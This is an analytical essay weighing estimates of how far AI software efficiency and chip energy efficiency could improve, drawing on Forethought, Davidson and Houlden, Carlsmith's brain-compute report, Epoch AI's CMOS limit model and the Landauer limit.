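Forethought's 13 OOMs of software progress cover more than three times the range that Whitfill and colleagues tested, and its total of 24 OOMs covers six times that range. Returns may already be falling within the data. The ECI rises by about 11 points per OOM from the smallest Llama 3.1 model to the middle one, but by fewer than 5 from the middle one to the largest. Some of this drop occurs because all three models were trained on the same amount of text.

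A slow decline in the capability gained per OOM would be hard to see but would matter a great deal. If each OOM added 10 per cent less capability than the one before, the average gain over four OOMs would be only 14 per cent below the starting value, a difference that the scatter between models could easily hide. Thirteen OOMs would then add as much capability as about 7.5 OOMs at today's rate, and 24 OOMs as much as about 9.2, and the total could never exceed 10 however many OOMs followed.

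According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, using 13 orders of magnitude more effective compute than Chinchilla would cut the avoidable loss about 200-fold, from 0.157 to less than 0.001. We can't tell from the formula how much a model's capabilities depend on that last small improvement in predicting text, so loss gives little guidance about capability at that scale.

Capability could also grow more than effective compute suggests. Greenblatt thinks that the best Go program that developers could build with 10^25 FLOP might be only 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute past the point where programs first beat the best human, yet would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. New software may also make capability rise faster with compute, as the move from LSTMs to transformers seems to have made loss fall faster with compute.

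More capability may not bring better results on every task, however. In the extreme case of noughts and crosses, an ordinary adult can already play perfectly, so no amount of effective compute would improve the result. Greenblatt argues that the best AI researchers achieve much more than the median one, so he doesn't expect returns to capability in AI research to fall off immediately above human level. But 6 SDs above the best person is a larger step than from the median professional to the best, and he considers it plausible that returns fall steeply just beyond the human range.

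## How much more efficient AI software could become

Forethought's figure of 13 OOMs for software is based on a comparison with the human brain. A person can learn a profession with much less computation than developers will probably use to train a model of similar ability, and the brain is unlikely to be the most efficient learner possible. The total room for improvement is therefore the efficiency gap between AI and the brain plus the gap between the brain and the effective limit, the point beyond which nobody could improve the software in practice.

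Tom Davidson worked through this argument in a Forethought note in February 2025 and again that August in a longer paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). The longer paper starts from a different future model and gives a range for each gap.

| | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | GPT-6 | A model that fully automates AI research |
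| Its assumed training compute | 10^29 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
| A human's lifetime learning | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Gap from the model to the brain | 5 OOMs | 2 to 6 OOMs |
| Gap from the brain to the limit | 4 to 12 OOMs | 4 to 10 OOMs |
| Total | 9 to 17 OOMs, midpoint 13 | 6 to 16 OOMs, midpoint 11 |

Thirteen OOMs from software alone would be nearly twice the rise in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts at about 7 OOMs from all sources, including post-training.

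Both totals start from a model that did not yet exist in 2025, so neither measures how much the software of that year could improve. One variant of Davidson and Houlden's calculation starts from 2025 software and adds 3 OOMs for the progress they expect before AI fully automates AI research, which gives a range of 9 to 19 OOMs. If software has since improved tenfold a year, Anson Ho's central estimate, it had gained just over one of those OOMs by October 2026.

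### The brain's compute

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s uses 10^24 FLOP in 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years. That is less than twice what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022. If the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is right, today's developers already use far more compute than a person does in 30 years of learning, but they lack software as good as the brain's.

The rate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. The one he trusts most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. It suggests 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Another scales up from a part of the brain whose function computers can already approximate, such as the retina. A third uses the brain's energy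 budget, and the fourth uses the rate at which its parts exchange information. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and he gives a less than 10 per cent chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

He asks how much computation would be enough with the right software, which is not necessarily the minimum. A very good program might need far less, because it need not work the way the brain does. The evidence from neuroscience is also limited. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but in 2020 no simulation yet behaved like the real worm across a wide range of conditions. Experts also disagree about the burden of proof. Some accept a simple model of a neuron until someone shows that it misses something, while others assume that the biological details matter unless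 proven otherwise.

Multiplying by 30 years leaves out evolution, which produced the brain's learning rules and inborn structure. Two facts make this omission more reasonable. First, as Davidson and Houlden point out, the human genome holds at most about 10^9 bits. The brain has around 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, so genes can't set the strength of each one. Second, an AI model's training compute also leaves out the years of experiments that went into its design.

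### The compute of a future model

Forethought got 10^29 FLOP by assuming that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing a model called GPT-6 Astra, which almost certainly used much less. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 such runs a month. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a run of 10^29 FLOP there would take 18 years. Lee expected another site, Colossus 2, to have more than twice this capacity by the end of 2026, but the run would still take up to nine years there.

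The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question from September 2025, also named Grok 4 as the largest model and asked whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP by June 2027. Mertens and colleagues used a third-party estimate of 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, about eight times the Grok 4 figure. The true maximum in late 2026 could be higher than either estimate.

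The August figure of 10^28 FLOP is more realistic. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Starting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, that trend reaches 10^28 FLOP in mid-2027 and 10^29 in late 2028. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. At that rate, it could do 10^28 FLOP in about two months.

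The table gives the gap in OOMs between a model's training compute and a human's lifetime learning, for several estimates of the brain's speed.

| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | Lifetime learning (FLOP) | Model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Model at 10^28 FLOP | Model at 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 4.7 | 6 | 7 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 2.7 | 4 | 5 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.7 | 2 | 3 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | −3.3 | −2 | −1 |

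Davidson and Houlden's range of 2 to 6 OOMs matches the first three rows for a model trained with 10^28 FLOP. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's compute is therefore wide enough to span all of it, although Davidson and Houlden also mean their range to cover uncertainty about the model's training compute. In the last row, which Carlsmith considers unlikely, a human lifetime takes more compute than training the model, so the comparison with the brain gives no reason to expect any headroom.

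If the February calculation uses Grok 4's compute instead of 10^29 FLOP, the gap to the brain is 2.7 OOMs and the total is 6.7 to 14.7 OOMs. But this substitution is valid only if the model is as capable as a person, and Grok 4 could not replace a human researcher. If a model that could do so would have needed 10^29 FLOP with 2025 software, the gap for that software was still 5 OOMs, regardless of how much compute developers actually used. The argument depends on how much compute a given year's software would need to match a person, which nobody has measured.

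Forethought fills this gap by assuming that each of GPT-6's operations is as useful as one of the brain's. Davidson and Houlden make a similar assumption about running the finished model. They suppose that a laboratory runs its model with as much compute as it used for training, about 10^21 FLOP/s. At the brain's rate, that is enough for a million people. A company with 1,000 researchers could run about 30 copies of each, thinking 30 times as fast, which is how they define full automation of AI research. These numbers are consistent with each other, but they are not evidence that a model trained with 10^28 FLOP would be that good.

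The comparison may also be unfair to AI, because a large language model learns law, medicine and dozens of languages, while a person usually learns one profession. If 10^28 FLOP gave a model as much useful knowledge as 100 human specialists, the compute per specialist would be 10^26 FLOP, and the gap would shrink from 4 OOMs to 2. But a model that knows a great deal and can't finish a long project hasn't matched one specialist, so comparing compute alone understates the gap.

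### Seven ways to learn better than the brain

The rest of the headroom comes from seven ways an AI system might learn more efficiently than a person. Davidson and Houlden estimate a range for each.

| Improvement | Gain | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10× to 100,000× | People don't live long enough to make full use of their synapses |
| More relevant data | 3× to 10× | An expert spends at most about 8 hours a day on focused, relevant learning |
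| Data of higher quality | 3× to 300× | Most people learn from material that is far from the best possible |
| Freedom from biological constraints | 3× to 100× | Signals in the brain are slow, and synapses adjust only to nearby activity |
| Combining the best human traits | 3× to 10× | People differ widely in ability |
| A better learning algorithm | 3× to 30× | Evolution searches blindly and often misses the best design |
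| Better coordination | 3× to 10× | People must communicate through language, while AI copies could share internal states |

The low ends multiply to about 7,000, or 4 OOMs, and the high ends to about 10^14, or 14 OOMs. The high end seemed extreme to Davidson and Houlden, who suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10 OOMs. The February note gives 12 OOMs, based on an unfinished version of this estimate.

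Some of the ranges are based on calculations. For human variation, Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling the computation in a person's lifetime learning corresponds to roughly 30 IQ points, so a gain of 100 points would take a little over three doublings, or 10 times as much computation. Other ranges are based on qualitative arguments. The brain can't use the same connection strengths in several places at once, as a transformer can, and it can't adjust every connection according to its effect on the final error. AI should benefit from not having these constraints, but chips have their own, such as slow access to memory. Evolution also shaped the brain's hardware and its learning rules together, which AI developers can't do if they have to work with existing chips.

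Several of these gains probably overlap. An engineering student who skips history and poetry gets more relevant data, but also more data about engineering. Genes that make some people more intelligent may work by improving the brain's learning algorithm. These overlaps should lower both ends of the range, but Davidson and Houlden lowered only the top. Better coordination also makes a team more capable, but it doesn't obviously make any one system learn more efficiently.

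Even if the seven factors didn't overlap, the high end would be unlikely, because all of them would have to be at their maximum together. If the factors are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, measured in OOMs, the median total is about 9 OOMs, and the total has a 90% chance of being between about 6.6 and 11.2. The midpoint of Davidson and Houlden's range is 7 OOMs, so their cut in effect subtracts about 2 OOMs for double counting.

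### Applying the Chinchilla rule to synapses

The largest factor, more data, comes from applying the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to the brain. Davidson and Houlden treat each synapse as a parameter and each second of life as one data point, which gives the brain 10^14 parameters and 10^9 data points. Under the rule, a learner with 10^24 FLOP should have about 9 × 10^10 synapses, a thousandth as many as the brain, and learn for about 58,000 years. No animal lives that long, so Davidson and Houlden find it very plausible that the brain is undertrained, even though its best ratio of data to synapses might be quite different.

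Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a well-balanced model could reach the loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts for the brain with 4.5 OOMs less compute than the brain uses. The corrected formula quoted earlier gives a similar result. With that formula, the brain's loss is 1.07 above the floor, almost all of it from lack of data. A network with 320 million parameters could reach the same loss on 6.4 billion tokens, using about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP. By the 6ND rule, the brain uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 50,000 times as much, or 4.7 OOMs more.

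This result is absurd if taken literally. It implies that a network smaller than the largest GPT-2 could learn as much as a person does in 30 years, and that Chinchilla, whose loss was 0.157 above the floor, learned far more. It also contradicts the first half of the argument, in which AI software is thousands of times less efficient than the brain. People evidently learn much more from each data point than the formula allows. The general idea may still be right, since a learner with a huge network and little experience would probably benefit from more experience. But the calculated size of the benefit depends on constants that researchers fitted to transformers trained on text, and there is no reason to expect the same constants for the brain.

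The saving also depends on what counts as a data point, since our eyes and ears take in more than one piece of information per second. At 100 data points a second, the saving falls from about 50,000-fold to about 450-fold. If the brain's total compute stays at 10^24 FLOP instead of rising with the amount of data, the saving is only about 7-fold. A gain near the top of the range, 100,000-fold, therefore has little support. The other six factors multiply to between about 700-fold and 900-million-fold, or 3 to 9 OOMs.

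### Upward and downward limits

Software progress could reach an upward limit on how capable a model can be with a fixed amount of training compute, or a downward limit on how little compute is needed to train a model of fixed capability. Davidson and Houlden intend their range as an upward limit and think the downward one could be much closer. They point out that nobody could train a model of human-level ability with only the compute that GPT-4 uses for one pass through its network.

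Thirteen OOMs below 10^29 FLOP is 10^16 FLOP, enough to train a billion-parameter network on about 1.7 million tokens, or roughly a dozen long books. The network would have to match GPT-6 after training on only those. Programmers could write in some of the knowledge by hand, but the count would then omit the effort of acquiring it, as it does with distilled models. It is harder to rule out the upward version, that a model trained with 10^29 FLOP could become as capable as one trained with 10^42 FLOP using GPT-6's software. Nobody can test this, because nobody can do a training run of 10^42 FLOP.

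The argument from the brain mixes the two directions. Its first step, comparing the compute a person and a model need to reach the same ability, is a downward measurement, and so is the calculation of how little compute could match the brain's loss. Adding these gains to an upward limit is valid only if better software multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale.

Some past efficiency gains, such as the gain from switching to transformers, seem to have grown with scale. If future inventions follow the same pattern, the upward limit could be well above what a downward comparison suggests. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that a limit on training compute could then also prevent researchers from discovering those inventions.

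The historical evidence also mostly points to a lower limit. Davidson and Houlden's range is much larger than any gain so far, which they consider a reason for scepticism. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by 2 OOMs in three years, but it found no examples of much larger gains over any period. Davidson has since accepted that this is weaker evidence against a high limit, because it concerns a fixed level of performance. As a better test, he suggests training the best possible model today with GPT-2's compute and estimating how much compute GPT-2's software would have needed to match it.

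The downward limit matters most for regulation. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A chip running at a sustained 10^14 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, 6.5 OOMs less than 10^28. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain implies that a reduction of 4 OOMs is possible, but the other 2.5 would require learning more efficient than the brain's. But some dangerous models may need much less than 10^28 FLOP to begin with, in which case a smaller reduction would be enough.

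### Interviews and guesses

Many of the estimates of how far AI could surpass the brain's efficiency are guesses. Davidson interviewed people about how AI could learn more efficiently than a person and how large each gain might be, then had others review the results. One critic asked why a better learning algorithm should improve efficiency 3-fold to 30-fold rather than 300-fold or 3 million-fold, since known physical limits hardly constrain the gain. The critic also worried that the paper's equations and simulations would make readers think the estimate had more evidence behind it than it does.

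Davidson agreed with much of this. He described the better-algorithm factor as a catch-all for unlisted improvements, which he had added at a reviewer's suggestion because the total would otherwise have been too low. He also agreed that the real uncertainty is wider than the simulations assume, and he added warnings to the paper. But he rejected the claim that the paper offers no evidence about the limit. He argued that readers can check the reasoning behind the gap to the brain and several of the seven factors, and that the interviews could have revealed no large gains.

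This defence supports the lower end of the range better than the upper end. If experts can think of several plausible ways to improve on the brain, the limit is probably some distance beyond it. But there may be better ways that nobody has thought of, so the known ones are weak evidence about the maximum. Davidson and Houlden write that avoiding biological constraints and making fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm could plausibly be worth more than their upper estimates.

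The total varies widely under other defensible assumptions. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, a model at 10^28 FLOP is only 2 OOMs less efficient than the brain. Leaving out the gain from more data and using the low end for the other six factors adds just under 3 OOMs, for a total of about 5. With a brain at 10^13 FLOP/s and the high ends of all seven factors, the total is 20 OOMs. Some headroom beyond today's software is likely, because even a total of 5 requires both a less efficient brain and smaller gains beyond it. But the evidence gives little reason to prefer 13 OOMs to 8 or 18.

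Gains of this size have happened in other technologies. The cost of a transistor, for example, fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson responds that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, while gains beyond the brain would have to start from the level evolution reached. Research also might not reach such a distant limit. According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an acceleration driven by software alone would last for more than one OOM.

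The estimate could probably be better. Davidson thought that another week of research and expert interviews might improve it substantially.

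## How efficient chips are and how far present technology can go

Chip efficiency is easier to measure than software efficiency, because makers publish their chips' speed and power draw. Most AI computation runs on GPUs, chips that began as graphics processors. Nvidia's newest is Rubin, which reached volume production in 2026. Nvidia gives Rubin's peak speed as 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit and 35 × 10^15 with 4-bit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts the chip's power draw at about 1.8 kilowatts. The table divides speed by power for Rubin and two earlier Nvidia chips.

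| Chip | Power | FLOP/J, 16-bit | FLOP/J, 8-bit | FLOP/J, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 0.7 kW | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.8 × 10^12 | no 4-bit mode |
| B200 (2024) | about 1 kW | 2.2 × 10^12 | about 5 × 10^12 | about 10^13 |
| Rubin (2026) | about 1.8 kW | 2.2 × 10^12 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^13 |

The 16-bit speeds of the two older chips come from Epoch AI's hardware data. The B200's other figures follow from a comparison by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, which found Rubin about 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation at 8 and 4 bits. Rubin's power use is the least certain number. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives a range of 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, and Rubin's efficiency would be about a fifth lower at the top of that range.

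When Forethought published its figure of 10^13 FLOP/J in early 2025, the best chips matched it only at 4 bits, but Rubin now matches it at 8 bits.

Nvidia also advertises 50 × 10^15 FLOP/s for Rubin at 4 bits. That is a "sparse" figure, which counts operations the chip can skip because one of the numbers is zero. The table uses only "dense" figures, which exclude those operations. Sharma uses sparse figures, but his values for the B200 at 8 and 4 bits look about twice as high as they should be, even for sparse figures. He concludes that Rubin isn't strictly more efficient per chip than its predecessor, but the table supports this only at 16 bits.

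### Peak and sustained efficiency

A data centre's FLOP/J is much lower than these figures. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs account for about 40 per cent of the power in AI data centres. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and electrical losses, so FLOP/J for the whole site is about 2.5 times lower than for the chip. Chips also usually run at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation. Together, these losses reduce Rubin's 8-bit efficiency to between 1.2 × 10^12 and 1.9 × 10^12 FLOP/J, and its 16-bit efficiency to between 3 × 10^11 and 4 × 10^11. Sharma uses a similar figure, 10^12 FLOP/J, as a typical sustained value for 2026.

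Nvidia is more optimistic about overheads. It says a 100-megawatt site of its own design can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, which works out to 2.5 kilowatts per chip. That leaves 0.7 kilowatts for everything besides the chip itself, whereas Epoch AI's ratio implies 2.7 kilowatts. Nvidia may be assuming that the chips run below full power.

### Better devices and shorter numbers

Over the long run, the FLOP/J of GPUs has doubled about every 2.7 years, or grown 29 per cent a year. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found a faster rate for the leading AI chips, a doubling every two years. In 2026, Epoch AI still puts the rate at roughly 40 per cent a year.

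How fast efficiency has improved since the H100 depends heavily on numerical precision. Over nearly four years, 16-bit efficiency rose only 1.6-fold, or about 12 per cent a year. At 16 bits, Rubin is no better than the B200 and hardly better than the 2.1 × 10^12 FLOP/J that Rahman reported for Meta's MTIA chip in 2024. At 8 bits, efficiency rose 3.4-fold, or 37 per cent a year. A developer who moved from 16-bit numbers on an H100 to 4-bit numbers on Rubin would see a 14-fold gain in efficiency, close to a doubling every year.

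That 14-fold gain is 1.14 orders of magnitude. Measured by 16-bit efficiency, better devices and designs contributed 0.2 orders of magnitude and shorter numbers contributed 0.94. Measured by 8-bit efficiency, the two contributed about equally. The results differ because designers choose how much of a chip to devote to each format, and Nvidia has favoured 8-bit and 4-bit circuits. The 16-bit figure therefore understates the progress in manufacturing, and the 8-bit figure probably overstates it.

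Older chips show similar one-off gains. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, could do 3.1 × 10^13 16-bit operations a second with its ordinary circuits and 1.2 × 10^14 with its tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers together. The B200's peak speed at 4 bits is about 600 times the V100's speed at 32 bits, but the B200 is only four times as fast when both chips run at 32 bits. William Dally of Nvidia said in a talk summarised by the National Academies that AI chips had improved upward of 1,000-fold over the past decade. Growth of 40 per cent a year would give only a 29-fold improvement in ten years.

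Gains from shorter numbers must soon run out, since there are only two halvings between four bits and one. On Rubin, going from 8 bits to 4 doubles the speed. If each of the last two halvings also doubled it, chips would become four times faster, a gain of 0.6 OOMs. But a one-bit number can take only two values, so a model would probably need more parameters to make up for the lost precision, which would offset part of the gain.

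### The brain at 20 watts

The brain draws about 20 watts. If it does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate, its efficiency is 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J. That is 23 times Rubin's peak efficiency at 16 bits but only 2.6 times its peak at 4 bits. It is about 50 times the efficiency of a whole data centre that sustains 10^12 FLOP/J.

Carlsmith's plausible range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain implies an efficiency of 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J. Rubin already exceeds the low end of that efficiency range at every precision. Sharma leaves out the lower half of Carlsmith's range and concludes that the brain is between 1.5 and 3.5 OOMs more efficient than sustained AI hardware. The brain's efficiency is therefore a much less certain benchmark than the chip specifications, and it isn't a physical limit.

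### A model of the limit

Epoch AI's estimate of the limit, published in 2023, applies to CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), the transistor technology of nearly all present chips. CMOS chips lose energy in two main ways. Switching a transistor releases heat, and so does changing the voltage on the wire that carries the result to the next transistor. Epoch AI adds the two:

E = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

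Here E is the energy per floating-point operation, and 1/E is the efficiency in FLOP/J. For an operation on 4-bit numbers, Epoch AI gives each quantity a range of values that chips might eventually reach. The midpoints in the table are calculated on a logarithmic scale.

| Quantity | Meaning | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q_S | Heat per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
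| N_T | Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| C_L | Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F/m | 6.3 × 10^-11 F/m |
| L | Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| N | Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| V | Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

The lowest value for Q_S is about ten times the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. The highest value for N_T allows for a tenfold overhead from control circuits. N has the same range as N_T because each switch charges at least one wire.

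Capacitance is the amount of charge a wire holds per volt. Today's wires are at the top of the range for C_L, and C_L hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Making a wire thinner lowers its capacitance but raises its resistance by more, so signals slow down. Better insulation between wires could reduce capacitance by a factor of four at most, because silicon dioxide, the usual insulator, has a dielectric constant of about 4 and a vacuum has 1. Spacing the wires further apart would make the chip larger, so signals would have further to travel, and even light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock. Epoch AI's range is therefore generous in allowing for a tenfold reduction.

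Epoch AI estimates wire length from transistor size. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, so they are about 100 nanometres apart. From the chip's power draw, Epoch AI infers about 240 nanometres of charged wire per transistor, five times the distance between neighbouring transistor gates. It assumes this ratio will hold as transistors shrink. The lower end of the range requires gates about 0.5 nanometres wide, roughly the width of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal. *Predicting GPU Performance*, an earlier Epoch AI forecast, expected shrinking to stop at or before 0.7 nanometres.

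Voltage matters most because the energy lost in wires is proportional to its square. Going from 0.6 to 0.1 volts would reduce that loss 36-fold. Today's chips use about 0.7 volts, and in theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036. But at that voltage a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved. Low voltage also makes circuits slower, so current leaks through them for longer during each operation. Studies of real circuits found that energy use was lowest at around 0.2 volts.

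Chip makers have had little reason to make chips slower to save electricity. In 2023, an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Running twice as many chips at half the speed would have saved some electricity but doubled the cost of the chips.

### From the midpoints to a 200-fold gain

At the midpoints, the transistors use 1.7 × 10^-19 × 300 ≈ 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation. The wires use 6.3 × 10^-11 × 4.9 × 10^-8 × 300 × 0.06 ≈ 5.5 × 10^-17 joules. The total is 1.07 × 10^-16 joules, which gives an efficiency of about 9 × 10^15 FLOP/J.

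Epoch AI's published figure of 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP/J is lower because it comes from a simulation that draws random values from the ranges many times and averages the results on a logarithmic scale. Most of the difference arises because a low value for one part of the energy doesn't cancel a high value for the other. Suppose that at the midpoints the wires and the transistors each use one unit of energy, for a total of two. If the wires use ten times as much and the transistors a tenth as much, the total is 10.1 units, about five times as high. Epoch AI also lets some of the quantities rise and fall together, which widens the spread and lowers the average a little further.

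The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. If the ranges are right, the limit has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between 10^15 and 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/J.

To compare this limit with the H100, Epoch AI converted it to 16-bit precision using the rule that energy grows with the square of the precision. The result, 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP/J, is 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/J, which is where Forethought gets its figure of 200-fold headroom. The table repeats the calculation for Rubin.

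| Precision | CMOS limit (FLOP/J) | Rubin's peak (FLOP/J) | Remaining gain | Years at 40 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^14 | 2.2 × 10^12 | 130-fold | 14 |
| 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^15 | 9.7 × 10^12 | 120-fold | 14 |
| 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 240-fold | 16 |

Forethought's rounded figure of 2 OOMs of headroom for current technology is still about right for 2026 chips at any of the three precisions. Chips would use up that headroom around 2040 if they improved at the historical rate. At the slower rate of 16-bit improvement since the H100, it would last about 42 years.

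The conversion between precisions is doubtful, however, because real chips gain less from shorter numbers than the square rule predicts. Going from 16 bits to 4 should raise efficiency 16-fold, but the gain is only about fourfold on the B200 and ninefold on Rubin. One reason is that the energy needed to move a number grows in proportion to its length, not to the square of its length. If all energy use grew this way, the 16-bit limit would be 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/J, and the H100's headroom would be about 840-fold.

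The ranges are probably more important. Rubin uses about 5.1 × 10^-14 joules for a 4-bit operation, which is enough to charge about 2,200 wires, each 240 nanometres long, at 0.7 volts. To reach the midpoints, engineers would have to reduce the capacitance per metre, the voltage, the length of each wire and the number of wires together, each to between a third and a seventh of its present value.

The chip industry's 2022 roadmap projects much less improvement. By 2037, it projects a supply voltage of 0.6 volts and a gate spacing of 38 nanometres, down from 48 in 2022, with no fall in capacitance per metre. If these values were the limit and an operation still charged 300 wires, the best possible 4-bit efficiency would be about 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/J, only 12 times Rubin's peak (1.1 OOMs). The roadmap is a forecast of what manufacturers will do rather than what physics allows, but the full 200-fold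 gain would require progress that the industry did not expect by 2037.

### Memory and other kinds of chip

Epoch AI's lower bound for wire length covers only wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Chips must also fetch numbers from memory centimetres away. At today's capacitance and voltage, sending one bit along a centimetre of wire takes about 10^-12 joules. Sending a 4-bit number one centimetre therefore uses as much energy as 75 of Rubin's 4-bit operations.

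Shrinking transistors doesn't bring the memory much closer. If arithmetic reached Epoch AI's limit and long wires had the midpoint capacitance and voltage, fetching a 4-bit number over a centimetre would use as much energy as about 700 operations. A chip could then approach the limit only on work that uses each number thousands of times per fetch.

Training often does this because it processes many tokens at once, but it is harder to do when generating text. Rubin can read 1.92 × 10^13 bytes a second from its memory, or 3.8 × 10^13 parameters at 4 bits each. To reach its peak speed, it must perform about 900 operations with each parameter it reads. Each token needs two operations per parameter, so the chip must process about 450 tokens together. A model writing one answer for one user produces one token at a time and would use about 0.2 per cent of the chip's peak speed.

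Faster memory can therefore improve AI systems without raising peak FLOP/J. Nvidia projects that Rubin systems will generate up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation on one large model, although their 4-bit efficiency is only about twice as high. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a new index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

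In-memory computing goes further by doing the arithmetic where the numbers are stored. The blog Open Thinkering describes one alternative design, first published in *Science* in 2023, that reportedly uses about 25 times less energy than a similar GPU on vision and language tasks. This evidence is secondhand and covers only selected tasks. Epoch AI's definition of CMOS excludes in-memory computing, but its model already ignores most of the energy spent on reaching memory, so these savings would mainly help chips approach the limit, not exceed it.

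Analog computing could exceed the limit because it doesn't need hundreds of switches for each operation. An analog chip represents numbers as currents or voltages, and currents that meet in one wire add up without any logic circuits. But electrical noise limits the precision, and converting the results back to digital form takes energy. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, an essay by the commentator Splitting Infinity, considers computing with light the most promising alternative to present chips. It rejects superconducting chips because they share the problems of analog ones, have larger components and need extreme cold.

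Using light only to carry data is a smaller change. An optical link avoids charging a long wire, so it can save energy between a chip and its memory or between chips. The wires inside arithmetic circuits use too little energy for an optical link to help. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's model, charging one takes about 1.8 × 10^-19 joules, while a single photon of the infrared light used in telecommunications carries about 1.3 × 10^-19 joules. A practical link needs many photons for each bit, so it would use more energy than the wire it replaced.

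## The Landauer limit and computing beyond it

A chip built on another technology could exceed the CMOS limit, but it would still release heat whenever it erased information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum amount of heat in 1961. It depends only on the temperature and how much information the chip erases.

### The heat from one erased bit

Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. Physicists describe the uncertainty about the state of a system by its entropy,

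S = −k × Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each state, the sum runs over all the states, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Before the erasure, both states have a probability of one half, so S = k ln 2. Afterwards only one state is possible, so S = 0. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, they gain that much entropy by absorbing heat of kT ln 2.

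At 300 kelvin, or about 27 °C, the Landauer limit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. One joule therefore allows about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) gives the same value, and Forethought rounds it down to 3 × 10^20.

The same reasoning applies to any operation that turns several possible states into one. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. In *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues calculate that the gate loses 0.824k of entropy, or about 1.19 bits, when its inputs are random. (Landauer's paper gave 1.18k, a miscalculation.) Less random inputs lower the loss, and the minimum energy falls with it, because the limit applies to each bit lost rather than to each operation.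 For an artificial synapse that seldom has anything new to learn, the average loss is only 0.0006k per operation.

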